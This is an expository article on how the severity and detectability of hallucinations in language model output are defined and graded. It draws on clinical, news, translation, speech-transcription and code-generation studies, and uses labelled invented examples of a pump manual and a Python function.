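# Severity and Detectability of Subtle and Obvious Hallucinations in Language Model Output

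## What severity and detectability mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are widely used examples. Some of the text they produce is false or unsupported, although it reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

The severity of a hallucination is the harm it would do if someone acted on it. Its detectability is the probability that a given reader, with given time and tools, notices it. The damage to expect from an error depends on both the chance that it gets through and what it is about. The common argument that unnoticed errors are the ones to worry about is plausible, but it covers only the first factor. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, where they say that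 a person reviewing the output can stop the obvious errors, while the elusive ones may go on to do damage.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a statement or code reference that a model presents as correct but that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A code reference is the name of a software package or function that a program relies on. The term "hallucination" does not imply that the model perceives or intends anything. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation because they involve no belief or intent to deceive.

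Researchers have used "hallucination" to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Later it came to cover false statements about the world in general.

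A factuality error contradicts facts about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers "Haruki Murakami" instead of Jon Fosse. A faithfulness error contradicts, or adds to, the document or request that the output should follow. In their example, a model summarizes a news article about an invented company, TechCorp, and writes that it beat analysts' expectations, although the article gives its quarterly revenue as $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion. A reader can find this error by checking the article, but to find the Nobel error they have to know the winner or look him up.

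The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues deal with such cases by asking evaluators to state in advance what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

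A second pair of terms overlaps with the first. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, illustrates both with an article about the American drug regulator approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Stating in a summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic hallucination, while adding a line about China testing a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic one, though the line may be true. Cossio acknowledges that intrinsic errors and faithfulness errors often coincide and that the field has not settled on one scheme.

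Some failures are borderline cases under the definition. An omission is the absence of something the output should have contained. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, treats omissions and hallucinations as separate failures. An omission leaves no false sentence for a reader to notice. Silent failures in software are similar, in that the code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result.

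A sentence can also be true and still mislead. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, a post on his website, Ehud Reiter gives an example from a generated basketball report. It says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because most readers come away with a false belief, though it isn't one under the narrower definition. This sort of error is hard to catch by checking facts one at a time, because a reader who looked up Thomas's score would find that the number was correct.

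### Two properties that vary separately

Reiter objects mainly that most academic work treats hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. He imagines a program that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. A false statement that the patient is vomiting is serious because it could lead to inappropriate care, while a false statement that the patient's wife is vomiting will probably not change the patient's care. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be the better one if fewer of its hallucinations are damaging. Clinical researchers have turned this idea into formal severity grades.

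The two vomiting sentences differ in severity but hardly in detectability, since they probably look equally believable to a doctor who reads only the summary. Detectability can also differ between two harmless mistakes. Pang and colleagues showed people a photograph with statements about it, some of them wrong. Everyone caught the false claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20 percent caught the false claim that a boat in the same picture was made of wood.

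An obvious hallucination is an error that most intended readers notice without looking anything up, and a subtle hallucination is one that most of them miss unless they check it. The table classifies errors by both severity and this distinction. Its first entry comes from Shao. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's joke about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The harmful and subtle entry comes from *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), a study of summaries written from patients' home measurements. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 177 mmHg, against an alarm threshold of 140, but the model's summary described blood pressure as within normal limits.

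| | Little harm if someone acts on it | Serious harm if someone acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Microscopic bees power computers, from Shao | One summary contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer", from Reiter |
| Subtle | The boat in the photograph is made of wood, from Pang and colleagues | Blood pressure is within normal limits, when the reading was 177 mmHg, from *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* |

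Anyone who reads both statements about the family history can see that they contradict each other, but can't tell which is false. A doctor who acted on the false one could overlook an inherited risk of cancer.

Severity and detectability are independent only in the sense that neither determines the other. They could still be correlated in practice, for instance if models got small details wrong more often than central ones. Finding out whether they are requires counting real errors.

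Engineers separated severity from detectability long before language models existed. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking what can go wrong in a process, experts score each possible failure for occurrence (how often it happens), severity and detectability. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) applies this method to radiotherapy and scores each from 1 to 10. Newcomers can easily misread the detectability scale, because a high score in that report means the failure is likely to stay undetected.

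Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. Reviewers rated errors in 36 generated discharge summaries on separate five-point scales for severity and detectability. The summaries were drawn from the records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. By the second round, the reviewers agreed well on both ratings. But a detectability score is an expert's estimate of what someone else would notice, and good agreement does not show that a busy ward doctor would notice an error.

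### A reader, a time limit and a means of checking

Suppose a chatbot advises a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Patients with that disease take the drug once a week, and daily doses can kill. A pharmacist would see the mistake at once, but a patient filling a first prescription might well miss it unless he read the label on the box. The mistake's detectability depends on who reads the advice, while its severity for this patient stays the same.

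The Guardian reported a similar case after asking health organisations to review summaries from Google's AI Overview, according to Search Engine Journal. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and possibly dangerous, but to someone without her knowledge it sounds like ordinary dietary caution. Google disputed the reporting and said many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

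A reader's means of checking can matter as much as their expertise. The error in the blood pressure sentence is subtle only for a reader who has the summary alone. A nurse who also had the reading of 177 would spot it in a second or two.

Detectability also depends on time, which Pang and colleagues included in their definitions. Five volunteers judged each pair of picture and statement and had 15 seconds to point to the wrong word. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it, and as elusive, their word for subtle, if at most two did. Errors that three people found also counted as elusive when the median response took longer than 12 seconds. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, kept these cut-offs but allowed 20 seconds, so the same error could have a different label in each dataset.

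With only five judges, the label also depends partly on chance. An error that 60 percent of all readers would find has roughly a one in three chance of being labeled obvious and about the same chance of being labeled elusive. The labels are therefore more reliable for comparing large groups of errors than for classifying single ones.

Knowing the type of claim does not seem to be enough to predict detectability without human judges. In the follow-up study, Pang and colleagues sorted the claims into six semantic types and found nearly the same mix of types among obvious and elusive errors. This contrasts with the first study, which described obvious errors as mistakes about the whole scene and elusive ones as mistakes about materials, attributes and local relations.

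That result fits a criticism by Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. They point out that every category in the usual taxonomies, intrinsic and extrinsic, factuality and faithfulness, depends on comparing the output with some reference. Annotators who apply these categories classify the text but don't record how readers respond to it, which they argue determines whether a hallucination causes harm. A hedged falsehood that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

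This account seems right about detectability but goes too far about harm. The difference in harm between the vomiting patient and the vomiting wife comes from what a doctor would do next, not from how anyone reads the sentence. Labels that don't depend on the reader are also practical, because annotators in different places can apply them to the same text and compare results. Müller and colleagues themselves call the taxonomies indispensable for annotation.

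Their own solution is a questionnaire. After a session with a chatbot, users rate ten statements on a five-point scale, two for each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. They tested it in autumn 2025 with 193 people, each of whom rated two of five commercial systems. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on subjects they knew well and some meant to trick the system, such as questions about people who do not exist. On a scale from −1 (least favourable) to +1 (most favourable), factual accuracy averaged 0.34 and presentation only 0.09. Participants agreed in 43.8 percent of cases that false information came across as confident and misleading, but in only 22.8 percent that it was frequent.

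Nobody checked whether the chatbots' answers were true, so these figures describe participants' impressions under conditions designed to provoke errors. A larger limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that users cannot report errors they cannot detect, so a system that is confidently and undetectably wrong will score well. One of the ten statements asks whether false information was easy to recognise, which participants can judge only from the falsehoods they recognised. The questionnaire captures readers' perceptions but misses the subtlest errors. Ordinary users face the same difficulty. In a survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14 percent of respondents were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

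### "Minor" errors and the measures of detection

In experiments on hallucinations, the terms "minor" and "major" can blur severity with detectability. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes minor and major hallucinations as differing in severity, but defines minor ones as subtle fabrications that are "not instantly identifiable" and major ones as substantial and noticeable. In its illustration, the minor version changes white to a pale violet hue and the major version changes it to neon green. Neither change would harm anyone. Reiter notes that in translation research, minor and major are grades of severity. When a paper on human detection reports that people miss minor errors, "minor" may mean only that the errors are inconspicuous, and such errors can be deadly.

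The detection rate is the share of erroneous items that readers mark as wrong. If forty of a hundred statements are false and a reader marks thirty of those forty, his detection rate is 75 percent. A false alarm is a correct item that he marks as wrong. The detection rate should be considered alongside false alarms, because a reader who rejects all hundred statements has a perfect detection rate but raises sixty false alarms. Pang and colleagues guarded against this by including correct statements and requiring participants to find the exact word that was wrong.

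A reader who accepts wrong output shows overreliance. One frequent cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. Both can be hard to distinguish from ignorance, because a person who accepts a false statement may have checked it and missed the error, or may never have checked it.

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to establish whether a statement is true. It differs from the time people actually spend. For the wooden boat, the median response took 2.3 seconds, which Pang and colleagues read as a sign that many participants accepted the statement without careful inspection. Settling the question would have taken much more time and effort, and perhaps nobody could have settled it from the photograph alone, since the follow-up study describes the boat's material as difficult to determine from the image. False alarms add to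 verification cost because somebody has to check each one. *CARE* describes the dilemma this creates for software that flags suspect sentences in medical summaries. A permissive setting misses errors, while a cautious one uses up the time that the automatic summary was supposed to save.

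## How experts grade severity in text and technical documents

Researchers have used "severity" to mean at least four things: how far a statement is from the truth, how confidently and specifically a model states it, how much it distorts the meaning of the original, and how much harm it could do. Many published severity scores do not measure harm. An error can be severe on one scale and trivial on another, so a finding that 30 percent of a model's hallucinations were severe means little unless the reader knows which scale the graders used.

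Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a similar problem with tests of hallucination detectors, which are programs that look for errors in generated text. The tests differ in what they count as a hallucination and in whether they label whole answers, sentences or single words. In one demonstration, the same detector output scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and its scoring rule. They conclude that scores from different tests are comparable only if the definitions, units and labels are compatible. The same caution applies to grades of severity.

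### Distance, confidence and meaning

Some early scales graded distance from the truth. In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Rawte and colleagues (2023) sorted hallucinations into mild, moderate and alarming. Mild ones were superficial, while alarming ones had almost nothing to do with the requested topic. In the same year, Manakul, Liusie and Gales released WikiBio-GPT3, a collection of biographies of real people written by the early model GPT-3, with their paper *SelfCheckGPT*. Human annotators labelled every sentence in the collection. Sentences that were partly false but still about the right subject were minor inaccuracies, and those that were pure invention were major inaccuracies.

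These labels can mislead a reader who is worried about harm. If a biography says that a businessman was convicted of fraud when the court acquitted him, the error is a minor inaccuracy, because the sentence has the right man and the right trial. A wholly invented sentence about a cheese festival would be a major one. Errors further from the truth also tend to be more conspicuous, like the neon green in the example from Nahar and colleagues, so these grades may reflect detectability more than harm.

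In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) graded how firmly and specifically a model states an invented detail. They generated 600 pictures in which a crucial detail was missing or unreadable, such as a clock without hands or a blurred name badge. They gave the pictures to three models and asked about that detail, using five prompts per picture. The mildest prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether the detail was visible, and the harshest was an order that forbade refusal. Since the pictures did not contain the answer, any specific name or time had to be an invention.

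The scale has five levels. At level 1 the model refuses, and at level 2 it describes the scene without supplying the missing detail, so neither level counts as a hallucination. Level 3 is a vague or hedged guess. Level 4 is a single confident value, such as a full name or an exact time, and level 5 is an elaborate or structured fabrication. In one example, a model was shown a watch with an unreadable display. Given a polite prompt, it answered that the watch "seems to read approximately 3:13". Given an order, it answered without hedging that the time was 3:13. By the scale's definitions, the first answer belongs at level 3 and the second at level 4, although the invented time is the same.

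The difference between a hedged error and a confident one matters to readers because a hedge warns them to check. But grading by this difference largely ignores what the error is about, so a hedged wrong guess at a drug dose would get a lower severity grade than a confident misreading of a kitchen clock.

Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, assign the severity levels. It received the prompt, the answer and a note that the detail was missing, but not the picture. Human annotators separately decided which answers were hallucinations. People also checked the severity grades for consistency, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the model. In all three models tested, the average severity score rose sharply between the first prompt and the second, then changed unevenly. Levels 1 and 2 are not hallucinations, and the paper doesn't report the proportion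 of answers at each level, so a higher average could mean that the hallucinations became more severe or simply that the model refused less often.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, graded how much errors in speech recognition distorted meaning. Programs that turn recordings into text sometimes add words that nobody spoke. The researchers ran seven speech recognition models on recordings of companies' earnings calls and selected passages on which the models disagreed most. Professional annotators listened to the recordings and marked any text that did not match the audio. Two annotators worked on each file, and a third settled disagreements. The dataset covers 3,611 recordings.

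GPT-4o mini also graded these hallucinations. A minor one has little effect, a moderate one partly obstructs the meaning or shifts the context, and a severe one contradicts or changes what the speaker said. Three of the speech models produced mainly minor hallucinations, though more than 25 percent of theirs were severe. For another three, more than 38 percent were severe. Moderate was the rarest grade for every model. Many of the hallucinations were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". On average, a model's ten most frequent phrases made up 55 percent of its hallucinations, which probably explains many of the minor grades. Barański and colleagues chose the passages to contain many hallucinations, so these proportions apply to unusually difficult recordings.

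How much an error changes the meaning is a better guide to harm than how far the wording is from the correct text. An extra "not" can reverse a finance director's forecast in a transcript that is otherwise almost word-perfect. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations even in transcripts with an error rate of 6.25 percent, or about one word in sixteen. But grading by change in meaning would also rate a reversed remark about the weather at the start of a call as severe, even though it would harm no one.

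The paper reports two agreement figures that are easy to confuse. Both are kappa values, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.87 on which words were hallucinations, not on how severe they were. The figure for severity, above 0.79, comes from running GPT-4o mini five times on each case and comparing the five answers. It shows that the grades are repeatable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

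Barański and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to find hallucinations in the output of one speech model, with the correct text available for comparison. Only about 30 percent of the transcripts it flagged contained one. This is a reason for caution about its severity grades, but it doesn't prove that they are poor, because finding a hallucination is a different task from grading one. Researchers would need to compare them with grades from people to know how good they are.

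### Harm to patients

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors grade errors by their possible effect on a patient. They used GPT-4 to write clinical notes from consultation transcripts, nearly all from a public collection of mock primary care appointments. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, which gave 450 notes.

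Fifty doctors compared the notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence, for £5 a note. Two of them reviewed each note, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience resolved their disagreements. The doctors counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. Either error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Under this definition, graders assume that nobody catches the error, so how easy it is to detect does not affect the grade.

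The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47 percent) and graded 84 of them (44 percent) as major. They marked 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45 percent) as omissions and graded 286 of these (16.7 percent) as major.

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes, and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. The headline rates understate this gap because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, while the omission rate is a share of sentences in the much longer transcripts.

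Of the hallucinations, 43 percent were fabrications, or content with no basis in the consultation. Another 30 percent were negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a condition a cause nobody had mentioned. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations, because someone reading the note without the full consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

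Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that often sets out the next steps for colleagues or the patient. The paper gives figures of 21 percent for the plan, 10.5 percent for the assessment and 5.2 percent for the symptoms. These seem to be shares of all 191 hallucinations, since they would then correspond to whole numbers (40, 20 and 10). If so, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan. Among the major omissions, by contrast, about 55 percent concerned the patient's current problem, 35 percent their background, including past illnesses, medication and allergies, and only 10 percent the information and plan given to the patient.

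Two authors then scored the errors for clinical risk, using a method adapted from the assessment of medical devices. It has five levels of consequence: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. A short-lived minor injury to one patient is minor, the death of one patient is major, and the death of several is catastrophic. "Major" therefore has two meanings in the study. An invented follow-up appointment could be major at the first stage, because it changes the patient's care, and minor at the second, because the patient loses only an afternoon.

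Asgari and colleagues' final risk score combines an error's consequence with its likelihood, which they based on how often such errors occurred in each set of 25 notes. The likelihood doesn't measure whether a doctor would overlook the error, and the method has no separate score for detectability, unlike the failure analysis that engineers use.

The grades affected which version of the system looked best. One version produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, while another produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Someone who counted only major hallucinations would choose the first, although it made 11 major errors in total and the second made 2.

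In one of the experiments that went badly, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them. This led to 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in an earlier experiment with a structured prompt. That experiment accounted for about 30 percent of all the major hallucinations in the study. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison, which contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The overall rate of 1.47 percent is thus an average over good and bad designs, and does not exactly describe any system a doctor would use.

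The main text gives no figure for agreement between the two reviewers, so it is unclear how many grades depended on the senior clinician. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. They tested a single version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may make fewer errors, and the share of those errors that are major could be higher or lower than 44 percent.

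Few medical studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, but without severity grades, these rates don't show how much more dangerous the systems at the top of the range were.

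Experts who grade harm use different scales. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, uses a three-point scale from "not harmful" to "highly harmful" and reports separate rates for hallucinations and omissions. A group of cooperating models hallucinated in 20.6 percent of cases on average, compared with 33.6 percent for a single model, and received a higher safety score. But ratings on this scale can't be converted into the "major" grade used by Asgari and colleagues, who asked specifically about diagnosis and treatment.

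### News answers and translations

Journalists have graded errors by whether they would mislead a reader. One example is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

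The journalists considered accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. For each, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". On the other criteria, a problem was significant if it had a material effect on that aspect of the answer. The test for inaccuracies is close to distortion of meaning, but it depends on what the reader would come to believe and doesn't require that the error could hurt anyone.

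Of the answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent for accuracy and 14 percent for context. The 45 percent can include answers in which every statement was true, because an answer could fail on sourcing by citing nothing or by citing a page that did not support a claim. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, three times the share of the next assistant, and this raised the overall figure considerably.

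Several problems can count as a single failed answer, as in one of Gemini's responses. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as evidence, altered a quotation from it and linked to another publisher's video, which contained none of the information. Such an accuracy error could damage the reputations of both Musk and the broadcaster, but the scale has no separate grade for that.

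The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The 45 percent figure is not directly comparable to the 1.47 percent in the study of clinical notes, because the journalists graded whole answers on several criteria, whereas the doctors graded single sentences. The clinical notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if hallucinations were scattered at random across sentences, about a third of the notes would contain at least one.

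Staff at each broadcaster rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated significant, and a central team checked the data again. These checks should have removed many exaggerated grades, but they were less suited to catching serious errors that a journalist had missed or graded too leniently. The broadcasters, who employed the graders, also had an interest in the outcome. According to the EBU (2025), they were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism.

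Other results broadly support the audit. Markowska (2026) says in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results. Between an earlier BBC round and the audit, the share of the BBC's answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent. The trade publication Advanced Television still cited the 45 percent figure in July 2026, in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the figure was by then more than a year out of date. ChatGPT's default model, for example, had changed by October 2025.

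Translators have a more elaborate way to combine many small errors with a few serious ones. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a reviewer marks each error in a translation and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or wrong terminology, and a severity. A minor error does not seriously hinder the reader, while a major one makes the text much harder to understand or use. A critical error makes the text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm. In a common version, these cost 1, 5 and 25 points, and a neutral remark costs nothing. The reviewer adds up the points and adjusts for the length of the text:

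Penalty per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

For example, a 500-word translation with ten minor errors scores 20, while one of the same length with a single critical error scores 50. The higher score means the second translation is worse, despite having a tenth as many errors. This fits Reiter's point that a system with more hallucinations can be the better one.

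However, the weights are conventions and don't measure damage. If a critical error carried a penalty of 10 points instead of 25, the two translations would tie. MQM also covers grammar and style, so a clumsy but accurate translation can lose points. Its definitions of major and critical errors combine two of the senses of severity, since a critical error may ruin the text or endanger someone.

### Technical documents

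There is little evidence on how experts grade the severity of hallucinations in technical documents. The studies described above covered clinical notes, questions about pictures, earnings calls and news answers, but not manuals, specifications or engineering reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often language models make serious errors in such documents. Their severity scales can still be applied to these documents, but the choice of scale greatly affects the results.

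Consider an invented example. The manual for an industrial pump tells a technician to switch off the power and lock the switch before removing the guard. He should then tighten four bolts to a torque, or turning force, of 36 newton metres, as shown in Figure 7. A language model turns this page into a checklist and makes four errors:

- It gives the torque as "about 63 newton metres", with the digits transposed.
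- It tells the technician to fit "zinc-plated washers, part number KX-2290-B, supplied in packs of four". The manual mentions no washers, and the part does not exist.
- It refers to Figure 8, which shows a nearby bearing.
- It omits the warning about the power.

Suppose that bolts tightened to 63 newton metres can stretch and later break while the pump is running.

The washers are furthest from the truth because they are entirely made up. The torque is 75 percent too high, but it is given for the right bolts. The figure reference is off by one.

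The washers also rank highest for confidence and specificity. Their finish, part number and pack size make them an elaborate fabrication, which is level 5 on the scale in *Tone Matters*. The figure reference now ranks above the torque, at level 4, because the model states it without qualification. The torque drops to level 3 because the model qualifies it with "about".

The torque error is the worst of the three when severity is judged by how much an error distorts the meaning, because it contradicts the manual. The washer error adds a step but leaves the original steps intact, so it might be moderate. The figure reference is a minor nuisance.

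None of these scales covers the missing warning, because they apply only to what the model wrote. Yet it could do the most harm. If the pump starts while the technician's hands are inside, it could kill him, and the death of one person is "major" on the consequence scale that Asgari and colleagues used. A broken bolt could badly injure someone, which would be "considerable" if one person was hurt and soon recovered. The error about the washers might lead to a call to the supplier and a day's delay, and the wrong figure wastes a minute or two.

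| Error | Distance from the truth | Confidence and specificity | Distortion of meaning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed torque | 2nd | 3rd (level 3) | 1st (severe) | 2nd (considerable) |
| Non-existent part number | 1st | 1st (level 5) | 2nd (moderate) | 3rd (minor) |
| Wrong figure reference | 3rd | 2nd (level 4) | 3rd (minor) | 4th (minor) |
| Omitted warning | No grade | No grade | No grade | 1st (major) |

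An engineer who knew the pump might change some of these grades. For instance, if KX-2290-B had been a real part of the wrong thickness, the technician could have fitted it and damaged the coupling. The mistake is harmless here only because the part doesn't exist, so the supplier can't send it.

The errors also differ in how easily the technician would notice them. He will discover the wrong figure when he turns to it and the false part number when he tries to order the washers. Nothing on the checklist would alert him to the wrong torque or the missing warning, although an experienced technician might notice them. The two most harmful errors here are also the hardest to notice, but an invented example can't show whether that is typical. To find out, engineers would have to grade the errors in a large sample of generated manuals, and technicians would have to read the same pages under working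 conditions.

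## How errors in generated code are graded

Unlike a generated checklist, generated code can be tested by running it. Researchers usually classify errors in code by when they become apparent. Some errors prevent the program from starting, some produce an error message partway through, and some never produce a message. This classification mainly describes detectability, although some papers use it to rank severity.

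### Four stages at which an error appears

*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines several earlier classifications into one with four categories. It sorts errors by their visible effects rather than their causes, so the categories apply to any model.

- A syntactic hallucination breaks the grammar of the programming language or leaves the code unfinished, so the computer can't read it as a program.
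- A runtime execution hallucination is grammatical but causes a crash or an error message when it runs. Typical examples are misuse of a library, which is a collection of ready-made code, and references to variables or functions that do not exist.
- A functional correctness hallucination runs but does the wrong thing, because its logic is faulty or it departs from the request.
- A code quality hallucination does its job but wastes memory or other resources, opens a security hole, or contains useless code that makes the program harder to maintain.

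Suppose a programmer asks a model for a Python function that opens a file of temperature readings and returns their average. The file contains 20, 22, a missing reading and 24. The correct answer is 22, the average of the three readings that exist. The model could get this function wrong in four ways:

| Faulty version | Result | Category | What would probably catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks a closing bracket | Does not start | Syntactic | The programmer's editor, or Python before it runs anything |
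| Calls a method that does not exist | Error message | Runtime execution | Python, when it reaches that line |
| Counts the missing reading as zero | 16.5 | Functional correctness | A test that includes a missing reading |
| Never closes the file | 22 | Code quality | A reviewer, or a program that checks code for bad habits |

The missing bracket will almost certainly be noticed, but the invented method may not be, because Python raises an error only when it reaches the line that calls it. If that line handles missing readings, the program could work for months until a sensor failed. Lee and colleagues note that errors of this type may appear only with particular inputs.

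The version that returns 16.5 might contain the line `total += reading or 0`, which adds zero when a reading is missing. This looks like careful programming, but the function then divides 66 by 4 instead of 3. Someone who can see the readings could notice that 16.5 is lower than all of them, which is impossible for an average. But with 999 readings of 22 and one missing, the result would be 21.98, and hardly anyone would question it.

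The categories are a poor guide to how much harm an error does. An average of 16.5 is harmless on an office wall display, but in an incubator's controller it could turn on the heating when the temperature is already right. The unclosed file may not matter in standard Python, which usually closes it automatically when the function ends. In some other languages, a program that ran the function every minute could eventually reach the limit on open files and crash.

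### Scores that rank the same error differently

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) applied the four categories to a program that should turn off a car's windshield wipers when the hood is open. They tested ten models with three prompts and gave the models several chances to repair their code. The longest prompt included a list of vehicle signals and a partly written program. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced a working program, and only with that prompt.

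Codex, another OpenAI model, received the same prompt and wrote a program that left the wipers on while the hood was open. Pavel and colleagues labelled this an "API knowledge conflict", meaning that the code misused a library's functions. Lee and colleagues list that label under runtime errors, although by their definitions a program that runs but doesn't do its job has a functional correctness error. One error can fit both categories because the label describes the cause of the failure, while the category describes when it appears.

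Pavel and colleagues also scored each program, starting from 1.0 and subtracting 0.2 for errors such as a missing import or an undefined variable, and 0.1 for using the wrong vehicle signal or handling a signal improperly. The program that left the wipers running scored 0.9, while one that stopped because of a missing argument scored 0.5. These scores make sense as a measure of how much repair the code needs, but they would rank the two programs backwards for safety, because a developer would notice the crash long before the program reached a car.

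Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, treat a hallucination as more severe if it is harder to detect and harder to fix. Code that runs but makes a false claim in its comments therefore ranks above code that fails to install. This definition of severity differs from those that researchers use for text, and it includes detectability. Because it leaves out the consequences of an error, it would rank a false comment in a hobby project as worse than a crash in a hospital's alarm system.

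### Hallucination or ordinary bug

Dasu and colleagues separate hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what the code relies on. A wrong boundary in a sorting routine is a bug, because the algorithm is real and only the boundary needs correcting. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because the module doesn't exist and the debugger would have to replace it.

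Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, count any code that fails to solve the problem as a hallucination, whatever the cause, and argue that the outcome is what matters in practice. Lee and colleagues would call all four versions of the sensor function hallucinations. Voronkova and colleagues would exclude the one that never closes its file, because it returns the right answer, and Dasu and colleagues would include only the one with the invented method.

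The perfect debugger test is less clear when the model also describes its code. Suppose the model comments, in the version that returns 16.5, that the function ignores missing readings. A debugger could still correct the arithmetic, but the comment would be false. Dasu and colleagues' examples of hallucinations include code that is claimed to satisfy a constraint but ignores it, so the comment would probably make this bug a hallucination, even though it doesn't change how far off the average is.

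The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since a list of real modules will expose an invented one but won't catch faulty arithmetic. It is less useful for predicting which errors people will miss, and researchers disagree about which those are. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. It gives the misspelled `pritn("Hello")` as an example of a mistake, and a confident call to a nonexistent function, `calculateSquareRoot()`, as an example of a hallucination.

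That is plausible for someone who only reads the code, because the misspelling stands out and the invented name doesn't. But in Python, both lines would stop the program with an error message. Gao and colleagues also class wrong logic as a mistake, a category they describe as relatively easy to spot and limited in impact. That description is hard to accept as a general rule, because counting a missing reading as zero is wrong logic, and neither Python nor a casual reader is likely to catch it.

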